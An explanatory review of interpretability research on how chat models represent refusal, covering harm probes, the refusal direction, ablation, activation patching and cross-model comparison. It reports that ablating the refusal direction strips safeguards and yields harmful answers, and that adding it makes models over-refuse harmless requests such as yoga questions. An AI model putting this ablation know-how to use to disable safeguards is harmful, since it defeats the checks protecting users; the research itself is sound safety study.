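# Does model architecture or training recipe determine how safety behavior is represented?

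## What is being asked, and how refusal is measured inside a model

In a chat model, a refusal is a reply that declines a request. Developers train their models to refuse requests they consider harmful. For example, if a user asks Meta's Llama-3 for a defamatory article about a US president, it politely declines. Before the model produces the first word of its reply, its internal state already differs from the state a harmless request would have produced. Researchers can measure that difference, and they can also alter it to see whether the model still refuses.

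Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, also refuses this request. Do the two models refuse by the same internal means, and what made them alike or different? One possible explanation is the architecture, the design of the network's computation. The other is the training recipe, which covers everything else that produces a model: the data, the training objectives and their order. Llama and Qwen have much the same architecture, so *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) compares Llama with a less similar model, Falcon-Mamba, which carries information along a text in a running memory instead of accessing the earlier words directly, as Llama does.

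The answer matters to anyone who builds safety monitors on these internal signals. If architecture determines the form of the signals, each new architecture needs a new monitor, but if the training recipe does, a monitor may stop working when the training data changes, even if the architecture stays the same.

### How a chat model is made

Training starts with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns the base model into a chat model, usually in several steps.

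In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers, some of which are refusals. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for identifying which texts a model saw in training, lists a safety and non-compliance category in the SFT data for OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). In the next stage, preference optimization, the model trains on pairs of answers, one better and one worse. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on these pairs without a separate model to score answers. For OLMo 2, Ai2 had GPT-4o grade candidate answers on helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following, then paired the best answer with one of the others. Harmlessness was not graded, which shows how indirect a preference stage's effect on refusal can be.

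Reinforcement learning, often the last step, has the model write its own answers and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from a second model trained on people's preferences. Where answers can be right or wrong, as in mathematics, a fixed rule can score them. Real recipes have more stages than this outline. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on OLMo 2's successor, lists a midtraining stage and a long-context stage before post-training. Any of these stages could affect how a model refuses.

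### Inside the network

Llama and Qwen are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers (32 of them in the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3). Each layer adds to the vector and never replaces it. This running sum is the residual stream. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and then an MLP block, a small network of its own, transforms each token's vector separately. For the token at position $i$:

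$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \mathrm{Attn}(x_1,\dots,x_i), \qquad x_i^{\text{next}} = \tilde{x}_i + \mathrm{MLP}(\tilde{x}_i)$$

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. Researchers call the vector at a given token and layer an activation.

Chat software wraps the user's instruction in a template, a few fixed tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The model computes the first word of its answer at the last of these tokens, so the activations there are a natural place to look for signs of whether it will refuse.

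### Four meanings of "represented"

To say that two models represent refusal in the same way can mean at least four things:

- Can an outside classifier read from the activations that a request is harmful?
- Which way does the direction that raises or lowers refusal point?
- Which components, at which layers, do the work?
- What information does the decision to refuse use?

Each has its own instruments, and two models can agree on one and part on the next.

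The easiest thing to test is whether harm can be read from a model's activations. Researchers train a probe, a simple classifier, on activations from labeled prompts while leaving the model unchanged. The usual measure of success is AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Perfect separation gives 1.0 and guessing gives 0.5.

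*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.982 for detecting harmful intent in 12 small models from four families. Each family included a base model, a chat model and a chat model altered to remove the refusal direction from its weights. The altered models scored within 0.003 of the intact chat models, so a model can carry a clear signal of harm without refusing. AUROC can also hide differences between detectors when scores are near the maximum. Two ways of fitting the harm direction scored 0.982 and 0.975, but they caught 79.7% and 70.6% of harmful prompts when the threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless ones.

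A probe can also score well by detecting wording instead of harm, because harmful and harmless test prompts tend to differ in both. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven chat models and got over 98% accuracy on prompts from the same datasets used in training. On two collections of harmful prompts not used in training, accuracy fell to between 0% and 43%. They then replaced the harmful content of test prompts with something innocent but kept the grammar, changing a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes still flagged most of the rewritten prompts as harmful.

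Llorente-Saguer's direction carried over to unfamiliar harm datasets. Part of the disagreement may come from the measures, since accuracy depends on a fixed cutoff that may not suit a new dataset, while AUROC depends only on how the examples are ranked. Controlling the wording of the prompts is a better remedy. Bosco and Srinivasan matched harmful and harmless prompts for sentence structure and vocabulary. A classifier that used only surface features then had an AUROC of 0.54, while a probe on Falcon-Mamba's activations reached 0.99, which indicates that the probe detected content. But amplifying the direction the probe had learned did not control refusal, so a model does not necessarily act on a signal that a probe can read.

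### The refusal direction

To find a direction that does control refusal, researchers mostly use plain averages. They run the model on a set of harmful prompts $H$ and a set of harmless prompts $B$, record the activation $x$ at a chosen layer and token, and subtract one mean from the other:

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{p \in H} x(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{p \in B} x(p), \qquad \hat{r} = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

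The vector $r$ is the refusal direction, and $\hat{r}$ is the same arrow scaled to length 1. Two interventions test whether behavior depends on it. Activation addition pushes an activation toward the harmful average, and directional ablation deletes whatever part of an activation lies along the arrow:

$$\text{addition: } x' = x + r \qquad\qquad \text{ablation: } x' = x - (\hat{r}\cdot x)\,\hat{r}$$

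In a two-dimensional example, suppose two harmful prompts produce the activations (4, 3) and (6, 1), with mean (5, 2), and two harmless prompts produce (1, −1) and (3, −3), with mean (2, −2). Subtracting the harmless mean from the harmful mean gives $r$ = (3, 4). Dividing $r$ by its length, 5, gives $\hat{r}$ = (0.6, 0.8).

Suppose a new harmful prompt gives the activation (5, 5). Its component along $\hat{r}$ is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Ablation subtracts 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), the part of the activation at right angles to $\hat{r}$. The harmless activation (1, −1) has a component of −0.2. Adding $r$ moves it to (4, 3), with a component of 4.8, close to the harmful average of 4.6. If the model then refuses a harmless request, the direction is enough to trigger refusal. If the model stops refusing harmful requests after ablation, refusal depended on the direction.

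To compare two directions, researchers use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle, and −1 for opposite directions. In the example, $r$ and the horizontal axis have a cosine of 0.6, an angle of about 53°. With thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always close to a right angle, so even a small cosine can be meaningful, though how small depends on where in the network it is measured. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) gives a chance level of 0.012 for directions in OLMo-3 if every dimension counts equally. Real activations vary much more along some dimensions than others, and allowing for that raises the chance level to 0.07. At the last template tokens, where the activations vary along only about 15 effective dimensions, unrelated directions can reach 0.41.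 A cosine of 0.1 is therefore no evidence of resemblance at those tokens, though it can indicate a faint resemblance elsewhere in the network.

The direction researchers find also depends on how they extract it. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares six ways of computing a direction for a different kind of refusal, in which a small Qwen model declines questions it cannot answer. Directions from methods based on differences between activations had cosines of 0.33 to 0.59 with one another, but only 0.09 to 0.27 with directions from methods based on the model's output. Researchers therefore need to extract both models' directions in the same way before they can attribute a difference between them to architecture or training recipe.

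### Thirteen models, one direction each

Most of this literature builds on an experiment by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged activations over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and template token after the instruction. This gave them a large pool of candidate directions.

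They used 32 more prompts of each kind to pick one direction per model. They chose the direction whose ablation lowered refusal most, provided that adding it induced refusal and ablating it hardly changed the output on harmless prompts. They also excluded the last fifth of the layers, because a direction found that late might only block the opening words of a typical refusal, such as "I cannot".

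The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests. Ablating the direction at every layer and token reduced refusals across the models and led to unsafe answers. Adding the direction at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Ablation lowered scores on general benchmarks by less than 1% on average, except on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to popular misconceptions, where every model lost between 1.0 and 5.9 points.

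The two Chinese families, Qwen and Yi, learned to refuse through fine-tuning on examples, and the other three through preference optimization. All five had a working refusal direction. This is some evidence that the choice between these methods does not determine whether such a direction exists, although the families also differ in many other ways.

The models are less alike in the details, however. The best direction came from layer 21 of 80 in the largest Llama-2 model and from layer 62 of 80 in the largest Qwen model, although the procedure keeps only the best direction, so it would not show a near-tie elsewhere in the network. On the 32 harmless validation prompts, adding the direction made a refusal close to certain in Gemma 7B but only about as likely as not in Llama-3 70B.

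The models also differed in their response to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. Removing the direction raised the share of requests in HarmBench, a standard safety test, that Qwen 7B answered harmfully from 7.0% to 79.2%. With the direction removed, Llama-2 7B's rate was only 22.6% with its own safety-minded system prompt, but 79.9% without it. To test whether the prompt's wording was responsible, Arditi and colleagues gave Llama-2's prompt to Qwen, and Qwen's rate was still 75.5%. Llama-2 therefore had some other way to turn written safety instructions into refusals, and Qwen had no equally strong equivalent.

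Arditi and colleagues present their result as an existence proof and concede that their method of finding the direction is probably not the best one. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) still uses that method, with the same removal and addition checks, on Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Later work such as *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that refusal involves several directions. Arditi and colleagues also left open what their direction represents. The harmful prompts used to find it differ from the harmless ones both in being harmful and in being refused, so the direction could encode "harm" or "danger" as easily as "refuse".

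### Harmfulness without refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used models' mistakes to distinguish activations that encode harmfulness from those that encode the decision to refuse. Chat models sometimes accept a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. When a model accepts a harmful request, the activation should resemble those for other harmful requests if it encodes harmfulness, or those for other accepted requests if it encodes the decision.

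Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the last token of the user's instruction grouped by harmfulness, regardless of how the model responded, while those at the last token of the whole prompt, after the template, grouped by the model's behavior. They chose these positions because the template tokens between them strongly affect how often a model refuses, even though the full instruction is available at both.

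Grouping alone can't rule out that the activations at the later token still encode harm and that the model misjudged it, so a causal test was needed. Zhao and colleagues took the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests at the instruction's last token and called it the harmfulness direction. Adding it to harmless requests produced refusals in Qwen2, Llama-2 and Llama-3, as adding the refusal direction did. To distinguish the two directions, they appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request such as baking a cake, the model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

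The test separates the two directions well, since they now push toward opposite words. It is weaker evidence that the refusal direction lacks information about harm. "No" is a word of refusal, and the refusal direction also produced it for a request about making a bomb, where the right answer is "Certainly". The direction therefore seems to push the model toward negative replies regardless of the facts of the request, and any harm information it also carries would be hard to detect.

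Other measurements support the separation. In slides on the same work, Zhao and colleagues report a cosine of about 0.1 between the two directions in Llama-2. Llorente-Saguer used four chat models from other generations and families, taking one direction from the prompt's tokens as a whole and another from the last template token at the same layer, and found them 73° apart. Each direction still distinguished harmful from harmless prompts on the activations used to fit the other, with AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.99. How well a probe classifies prompts therefore doesn't show which of the two directions it has found.

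The angle between the directions varies by layer and by model. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine between them across the full depth of two models. In Llama-3.1 8B, it peaked around layer 12 and fell in the late layers. In Qwen2.5 7B, it stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network, with no peak in the middle. How similar the two models look could therefore depend on which layer is compared. Chua and colleagues describe some of the differences between families as architectural, but both models are transformers and their training also differed, so this comparison can't establish that architecture is responsible.

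### Which parts do the work, and what they use

Researchers usually locate the components responsible for refusal with activation patching. They run the model on one prompt and save an activation, then run it on a second prompt and replace the corresponding activation with the saved one. If the second prompt is harmless and the model now refuses it, the copied activation carried something that causes refusal. Repeating this for each layer, attention head and MLP block shows which ones affect refusal.

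Arditi and colleagues began with this approach. In *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the post that previewed their paper, they report that patching gave them the rough outline of a circuit but little insight, so they turned to directions. In one small model, Qwen 1.8B, they later identified the eight attention heads that contribute most to the refusal direction at the last token. On ordinary harmful prompts, those heads draw mainly on the tokens of the instruction. This result shows, for one model, a route by which harmful content can affect the decision whether to refuse.

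Patching can also show what kind of information travels along such a route. Reblitz-Richardson asked whether refusal depends on a model's broader moral knowledge or only on a narrow signal of harm. The study used three datasets of moral and neutral text to find a small set of directions, the "moral subspace", that captures moral content in OLMo-3 7B. It then copied larger and larger slices of this subspace between 42 pairs of matched requests. As the slices grew, the model's moral judgments increasingly followed the copied content, but its refusals evidently used less of this moral detail. Their response leveled off at what a single harm direction achieved, and about three-quarters of the causal input to refusal lay outside the moral subspace.

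A smaller check on other model families gave mixed results. In Llama-3.1 8B, copying broad moral content did shift refusals, while the Qwen2.5 7B sample was too small to tell. Reblitz-Richardson treats only the OLMo-3 result as a full causal test, so the contrast with Llama is tentative. If the contrast holds up, OLMo-3 and Llama would refuse many of the same requests based on different information, and neither a probe score nor a successful ablation would have revealed this difference.

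## Four answers and where they disagree

If OLMo-3 and Llama refuse based on different information, the difference must come from how their developers built them. Researchers give four kinds of answer to what determines how a model represents refusal. Some think capable models all arrive at much the same solution, so the differences are superficial. Others attribute the differences to post-training, to pretraining or to architecture. Many researchers hold more than one of these views, and some of the dispute arises because they use "represented" in different senses.

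### Convergence

Bosco and Srinivasan conclude that refusal is a function that every model learns rather than a property of the transformer. Cristofano (2026), in *Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs*, goes further and hypothesizes that refusal comes from one circuit that all models share. The reasoning is that developers train their models on similar text and want them to refuse similar requests, so the models should learn the same solution whatever their architecture.

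*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes a more general version of this argument, that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave. Pictures and text are like shadows of the same world, and a good enough model of either should recover that world.

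Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why models would converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves less room for models to differ. Larger models are also more likely to reach the best representation, if there is one. Finally, deep networks tend toward simple solutions, so large models should settle on the same simple one even though they could fit the data in many ways.

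They also give a proof for an idealized world made of discrete events, in which a picture and a caption each record an event without losing anything. Suppose a model learns to distinguish observations that occur close together from unrelated ones. Under suitable conditions, it ends up with vectors $f$ whose inner products satisfy

$$\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(a \mid b)}{P(a)} + c$$

where $c$ is a constant. The fraction is how much more likely $a$ becomes when $b$ is nearby. Lossless records preserve these probabilities, so a model of pictures and a model of captions reach the same inner products, up to a constant. Real captions leave a lot out, and Huh and colleagues accept that the proof doesn't strictly cover them.

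Their main measurement compares nearest neighbors. For each of $n$ captioned pictures, they find the $k$ most similar pictures according to a vision model, $N_k^A(i)$, and the $k$ most similar captions according to a language model, $N_k^B(i)$. The score is the average overlap:

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1. With $k$ = 10, that means fewer than two of the ten nearest neighbors were shared on average, compared with about 0.1 expected by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates poor alignment or strong alignment with noise.

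Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) have since narrowed the claim in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which showed that common comparisons favor large models. When there are few examples, wide networks look similar on many measures even if they are unrelated. Deep networks score higher because researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers, and two 80-layer models have 6,400 pairs while two 32-layer models have only 1,024. To correct for both effects, they shuffled which picture went with which caption, recomputed the scores, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. The trend toward convergence then largely disappeared for global measures, which compare the relations among all the examples, but it remained for measures that compare only each example's nearest neighbors.

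*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changed both whether a measure was local or global and whether it counted exact distances. The paper used a global measure that compares which links make up the shortest tree connecting all the examples, but ignores the lengths of those links. Models converged on that measure too. Agreement weakened when the lengths also had to match. The models therefore agree much more on which examples are related than on how far apart they are.

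The score also depends on the size of the test set. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) increased the pool of possible neighbors from 1,024 to 15 million in *Back into Plato's Cave*, the score between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organize the detail within them differently.

Studying refusal means comparing language models, which all learn from text, so convergence is more plausible here than between text and images. Koepke and colleagues found that agreement between models of the same kind held up as the pool grew. But "harmful or harmless" is a very broad distinction, so two models could agree on it while sharing little else. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that measured similarity depends on the test data as well as on the models.

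The Platonic argument also gives more reason to expect models to converge in how they represent harm than in how they represent refusal. Text contains many regularities about what hurts people, but developers choose which requests a model should decline. Huh and colleagues limit their argument to systems trained for many tasks, because a narrow task may be solvable with shortcuts. If refusal training is narrow in this sense, different models could learn different shortcuts.

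Some evidence counts against a universal circuit. In *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), ablating the refusal direction reduced refusals in Command-R and, more weakly, in Mistral and Llama, but increased them in Qwen and Gemma. Arditi and colleagues had reduced refusals in Qwen and Gemma models with the same kind of intervention, so the conflict may come from differences in model version or procedure. But if the result depends this much on either, one successful ablation is weak evidence for a mechanism that all models share.

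### Post-training

Developers use particular examples and a particular objective to train models to refuse, so the internal form of refusal plausibly depends on those choices.

The best argument for this view uses truthfulness as a comparison. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their post-trained versions. They used the same averaging method to extract two directions from each model, one for refusal and one that separates true statements from false ones. The truthfulness direction was nearly the same before and after post-training, and a direction from one model worked in the other. The refusal direction changed, and the base model's version had limited effect in the post-trained model. The averaging method alone can't explain this change, since it produced a stable direction for truthfulness.

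Experiments that vary the training method also suggest that the training recipe matters. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained the same base models with three objectives and obtained different refusal directions, though the preference-trained models were trained on partly different prompts. Reblitz-Richardson calls the refusal signal in OLMo-3 "a fresh post-training construction".

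However, Du and colleagues also found that adding the post-trained model's refusal direction to the base model made it refuse. The base model must therefore already have had some way to turn that direction into a refusal, even if it did not normally produce the direction itself.

### Pretraining

On this view, a model learns what harm is from ordinary text, and post-training only connects that knowledge to refusal. In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained probes on base and chat models from five families. After the first few layers, the probes distinguished malicious from normal prompts with over 95% accuracy and did about as well on base models as on chat models.

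Zhou and colleagues then converted activations from the middle layers into the words the network would produce if it stopped there. In chat models, normal prompts gave positive words and malicious prompts gave negative ones, and later layers turned these into the opening of an answer or a refusal, respectively. Base models did not show this pattern. They concluded that pretraining teaches models the ethical concepts and post-training links those concepts to a response.

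The probes may have separated prompts by style rather than harm, a weakness Wang and colleagues found in their own probes. The malicious prompts came from safety datasets, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the normal ones. Zhou and colleagues take the near-chance accuracy before the first layer as evidence against overfitting. But at that point the last token's vector contains nothing from the rest of the prompt, so a probe could detect neither style nor harm.

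Other evidence doesn't depend on those prompts. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) studied 14 base and chat models and found separate directions for moral concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty. These directions emerged in pretraining, and post-training altered them selectively. In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024), models trained on responses without the matching instructions still learned to reject unsafe requests. Their training never paired a request with a refusal, so they must already have been able to recognize the kind of request being refused. Pretraining did not supply everything, however, because the models learned from the responses when to refuse.

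The post *base llms refuse too* goes further, arguing that pretraining teaches refusal itself. Three base models refused 48% of harmful requests on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. In Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5, the refusal direction from the chat model also controlled refusal in the base model, which suggests that fine-tuning strengthened an existing mechanism. The result was less clear for LLaMA 1, whose pretraining data predates ChatGPT.

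Commenters on the post questioned whether the newer base models had been trained only on ordinary text. Alibaba included instruction data in the pretraining of Qwen2, the successor to the model in the test, and Google filtered unsafe material out of Gemma 2's pretraining data. The pretraining view is harder to test on a base model trained on refusals written by a chatbot, because that model has already had some of the training that usually comes in post-training.

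### Architecture

A network's architecture limits how it can compute refusal. Falcon-Mamba has neither attention heads nor MLP blocks, so its refusal circuit cannot be built from the same components as Llama's. Bosco and Srinivasan combine this point with convergence, arguing that the two models share a refusal representation but that researchers must read it at a different place in each architecture.

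The claim is harder to establish for models that are all transformers. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) gave three models the same kind of training, then located the attention heads most closely associated with refusal. These heads were in the last fifth of the network in Llama and Qwen, but spread from about 12% to 60% of the way through in Gemma. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) divides the families differently, describing "a fundamental architectural divergence" between Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. Llama's refusal direction corresponded closely to the words of an apology, while Qwen's corresponded mostly to unrelated tokens, with an occasional "NO".

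Neither comparison isolates architecture, because the models' pretraining data also differed, and giving them all the same post-training doesn't remove that difference. Nguyen and colleagues also attribute some of the differences among their three models to architecture, but they suggest that Gemma may stand out because Google trained it to imitate a larger model, which would be an effect of the training recipe.

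### What each view predicts

The four views often concern different things. The pretraining view is mainly about whether harm can be read from the activations, and the post-training view is mainly about the direction that controls refusal. The architecture view is about which components produce safety behavior and where they are in the model. The convergence view covers both the harm signal and the refusal direction, as long as one model's activations may be rotated to match another's.

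A single model could therefore fit all four answers. It could learn about harm from text, acquire a refusal direction in post-training, compute that direction in layers that depend on its architecture, and still have representations that resemble other models' after a rotation. Reblitz-Richardson holds that OLMo-3 learned moral content in pretraining but acquired its refusal mechanism afterwards. Nguyen and colleagues say pretraining, post-training and architecture all play a role. Zhou and colleagues treat safety as a product of both pretraining and post-training.

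The views conflict when each is taken to identify the main cause. The table lists the results one would then expect under each view if an experiment changed one factor and held everything else fixed.

| Main cause | Change only the architecture | Change only the post-training | Change only the pretraining data | Change only the seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence | Same signals after a rotation | Same signals if the model refuses the same requests | Same signals if the data are broad enough | Same signals after a rotation |
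| Post-training | Little change | Refusal direction changes | Little change | Little change |
| Pretraining | Harm signal stays | Harm signal stays, its link to refusal changes | Harm signal changes | Little change |
| Architecture | Location and components change | Location mostly stays | Location mostly stays | Location mostly stays |

Changing only the architecture tests the architecture view well, but it can't decide among the other three, which all predict little change. Changing the post-training should alter refusal on both the pretraining and the post-training view, so the useful test is whether the harm signal stays fixed when refusal changes. The seed column is an inference, since none of these views covers chance in much detail.

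### The remaining disagreements

The most basic disagreement is about what counts as the same representation. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), which ranks the possible criteria, cites a result that models trained on prediction tasks can recover the same representation up to an invertible linear map. Such a map can change angles and distances, so two models could carry the same information even if the angles between the refusal direction and other directions differ from one model to the other. Researchers who allow any invertible linear map would call these representations the same, while those who require equal angles would not.

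Similar geometry may not show that two models represent the same thing either. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues, against the Platonic hypothesis, that matching structures do not establish what they represent. If a signal appears for both harmful requests and alarming wording, it could represent either or both, so two models could share that signal exactly without sharing a representation of harm.

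Whether refusal survives a change of architecture depends partly on this choice of criterion, but also on whether a direction taken from a transformer controls refusal in a model without attention. Comparisons between Llama and Qwen can't settle that factual question, because both use attention.

The dispute over whether refusal is inherited from the base model or built by post-training also mixes two measures. Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine of only 0.155 between the base and chat models' refusal directions in OLMo-3, and concluded that post-training built the mechanism. *base llms refuse too* relied on whether a direction still works after being moved between models. Pushing activations along one direction can move them far enough along another to have an effect, even if the cosine between the two is low, so both results could hold in the same model.

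It is also unclear what post-training changes. Post-training could create a new direction, connect an existing harm signal to a new output, or strengthen an existing refusal mechanism. All three would make a model refuse more often, so behavior alone can't distinguish them.

Random variation between training runs could affect the answer to each of these questions. *From Plato to Aristotle* cites earlier findings that networks trained from different seeds develop measurably different representations. If two training runs of the same Llama model differed as much as Llama and Qwen do, neither architecture nor recipe would be needed to explain the difference between the families.

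Finally, researchers disagree about how much they can conclude from existing comparisons. Some describe differences between model families as architectural, while Reblitz-Richardson warns that the models compared differ in lineage, size, tokenizer (the system that splits text into tokens) and type of training all at once. The proposed remedy is to vary one of these at a time, for example by training a single base model with and without step-by-step reasoning.

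## When two models count as representing refusal in the same way

The cosine between a refusal direction from Qwen2.5 7B and one from Gemma 2 9B is meaningless, even though both models represent a token as a vector of 3,584 numbers, which makes the cosine easy to compute. The models were trained separately, so the 17th number in a Qwen vector has no particular connection with the 17th number in a Gemma vector.

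### Each model has its own coordinates

A transformer's coordinates are arbitrary, as a little algebra shows. An MLP block computes $F(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x)$, where $x$ is an activation, the two $W$s are weight matrices and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. Take any rotation $Q$, a matrix that turns every vector but preserves lengths and angles. Replace $W_{\text{in}}$ with $W_{\text{in}}Q^\top$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ with $QW_{\text{out}}$, and feed the new block the rotated activation $Qx$. Since $Q^\top$ undoes $Q$, the output is

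$$QW_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}Q^\top Qx) = QF(x)$$

The residual stream then holds $Qx + QF(x) = Q(x + F(x))$, which is the old result rotated. Most current models also rescale each vector according to its length before each block, and rotation leaves length unchanged. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, points out that the model's output therefore stays the same, as long as the same rotation applies to every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that models with an older kind of normalization, which also subtracts the mean, need some rewriting first.

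In the earlier two-dimensional example, the refusal direction was (3, 4). Rotating the model by 90° turns this direction into (−4, 3). The cosine between the two directions is 0, but the original and rotated models refuse exactly the same requests for the same reasons.

Separately trained models start from different random weights, and nothing in training makes them use the same coordinates. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine small Pythia models trained from different seeds, using sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. A dictionary from one model reconstructed another model's activations worse than a constant guess. After a single rotation, fitted on one batch of activations, the dictionary worked almost as well as it did on its own model.

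McCann concludes that the models, which have only 70 million parameters, differ by an essentially random rotation. But the paper reports that the dictionaries' features line up across models without any rotation, with an average cosine above 0.9, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. The algebra holds whether or not McCann is right, so a raw cosine between separately trained models can't show whether they refuse in the same way.

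### Choosing a map

To compare such models, researchers run both on the same texts and fit a map that carries one model's activations onto the other's. The more freedom the map has, the less a good fit means. Suppose two models represent three requests as follows:

| Request | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Build a bomb | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Write a threatening letter | (1, 0) | (5, 0) |
| Bake bread | (0, 5) | (0, 1) |

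Model A groups the requests by harm, so the bomb and the letter are 1 apart and the bread is 5 from the bomb. Model B groups them by format, so the bomb and the bread, both requests for instructions, are 1 apart and the letter is 5 from the bomb. Yet the linear map $(x, y) \to (5x,\, y/5)$ carries A's points onto B's, so a researcher who allows any linear map would report perfect agreement. No rotation could produce that agreement, because rotations preserve distances and the bomb and the bread would stay 5 apart.

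Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proved that if activations have at least as many dimensions as there are examples, a measure that ignores invertible linear maps can't distinguish one representation from another, unless some examples' activations are exact linear combinations of others. Refusal research usually has fewer examples than dimensions. Arditi and colleagues found their refusal directions with 256 prompts, and a 3,584-dimensional activation has 14 times that many dimensions. An unrestricted linear map fitted on those prompts could match the activations of almost any two models.

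One argument for free maps is that they seem to change nothing that matters, because the next layer of a network can undo any invertible linear map by adjusting its weights. Kornblith and colleagues reply that training depends on how activations are scaled, and that networks trained from different starting weights tend to agree on which directions vary most. A free map discards that agreement. In a transformer, stretching also changes different vectors' lengths by different amounts, so the normalization step would no longer give equivalent results.

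Requiring the map to be a rotation is stricter, but some rotation will still map any vector onto any other of the same length. In 3,584 dimensions, a rotation has about 6.4 million adjustable numbers. Researchers should therefore fit the rotation on ordinary text and only then test whether it maps one model's refusal direction onto the other's. The same precaution applies when they compare Llama with a model of another architecture, such as Falcon-Mamba. Even with a good map, a poor choice of layers can make similar models look different.

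### Models with a common ancestor

Comparing a chat model with its base model does not require a map between their coordinates. Post-training starts from the base model's weights and adjusts them in small steps. Rotating the coordinates would mean changing every matrix in the network together, and no training objective rewards that, because the output would be unchanged.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, provide evidence that coordinates survive further training. They built statistical tests for whether two models started from the same random weights. One version matches units in the two models' MLP blocks by their weights, which are directions in the residual stream. Each unit tends to match the unit at the same position in the other model if the models are related, whereas matches between unrelated models are random.

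The tests identified all 69 related pairs among 21 models with Llama 2's architecture. One of the models, Llemma, had trained on another 750 billion tokens after Llama 2, more than a third as many as Llama 2 itself was trained on. Cosines between directions in related models are therefore meaningful. The low cosine of 0.155 that Reblitz-Richardson reports between the refusal directions of OLMo-3's base and chat models reflects a change in the direction and not just a change of coordinates.

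Models in the same family don't necessarily share an origin, since a developer may train each size from new random weights. But Meta made Llama 3.2 1B and 3B by cutting down Llama 3.1 8B, and Zhu and colleagues traced the layers of both smaller models back to particular layers of the 8B model.

### Do different directions mean different mechanisms?

Within a single model, the coordinates are fixed, so a low cosine between two directions shows that they differ, but the model may still have only one way of refusing.

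*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* extracts directions for 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Some kinds concern harmful requests, such as hate speech, and others concern requests that are incomplete, ask for something the model can't do, or treat the model as a person. In Gemma, the median cosine between pairs of these directions was 0.57. The directions for hate speech and help with crimes had a cosine of 0.92, while those for incomplete requests and for harmless requests that look harmful were nearly at right angles. Sampling noise can't explain the differences, because redrawing the prompts for any one kind gave directions with cosines of about 0.95 or more.

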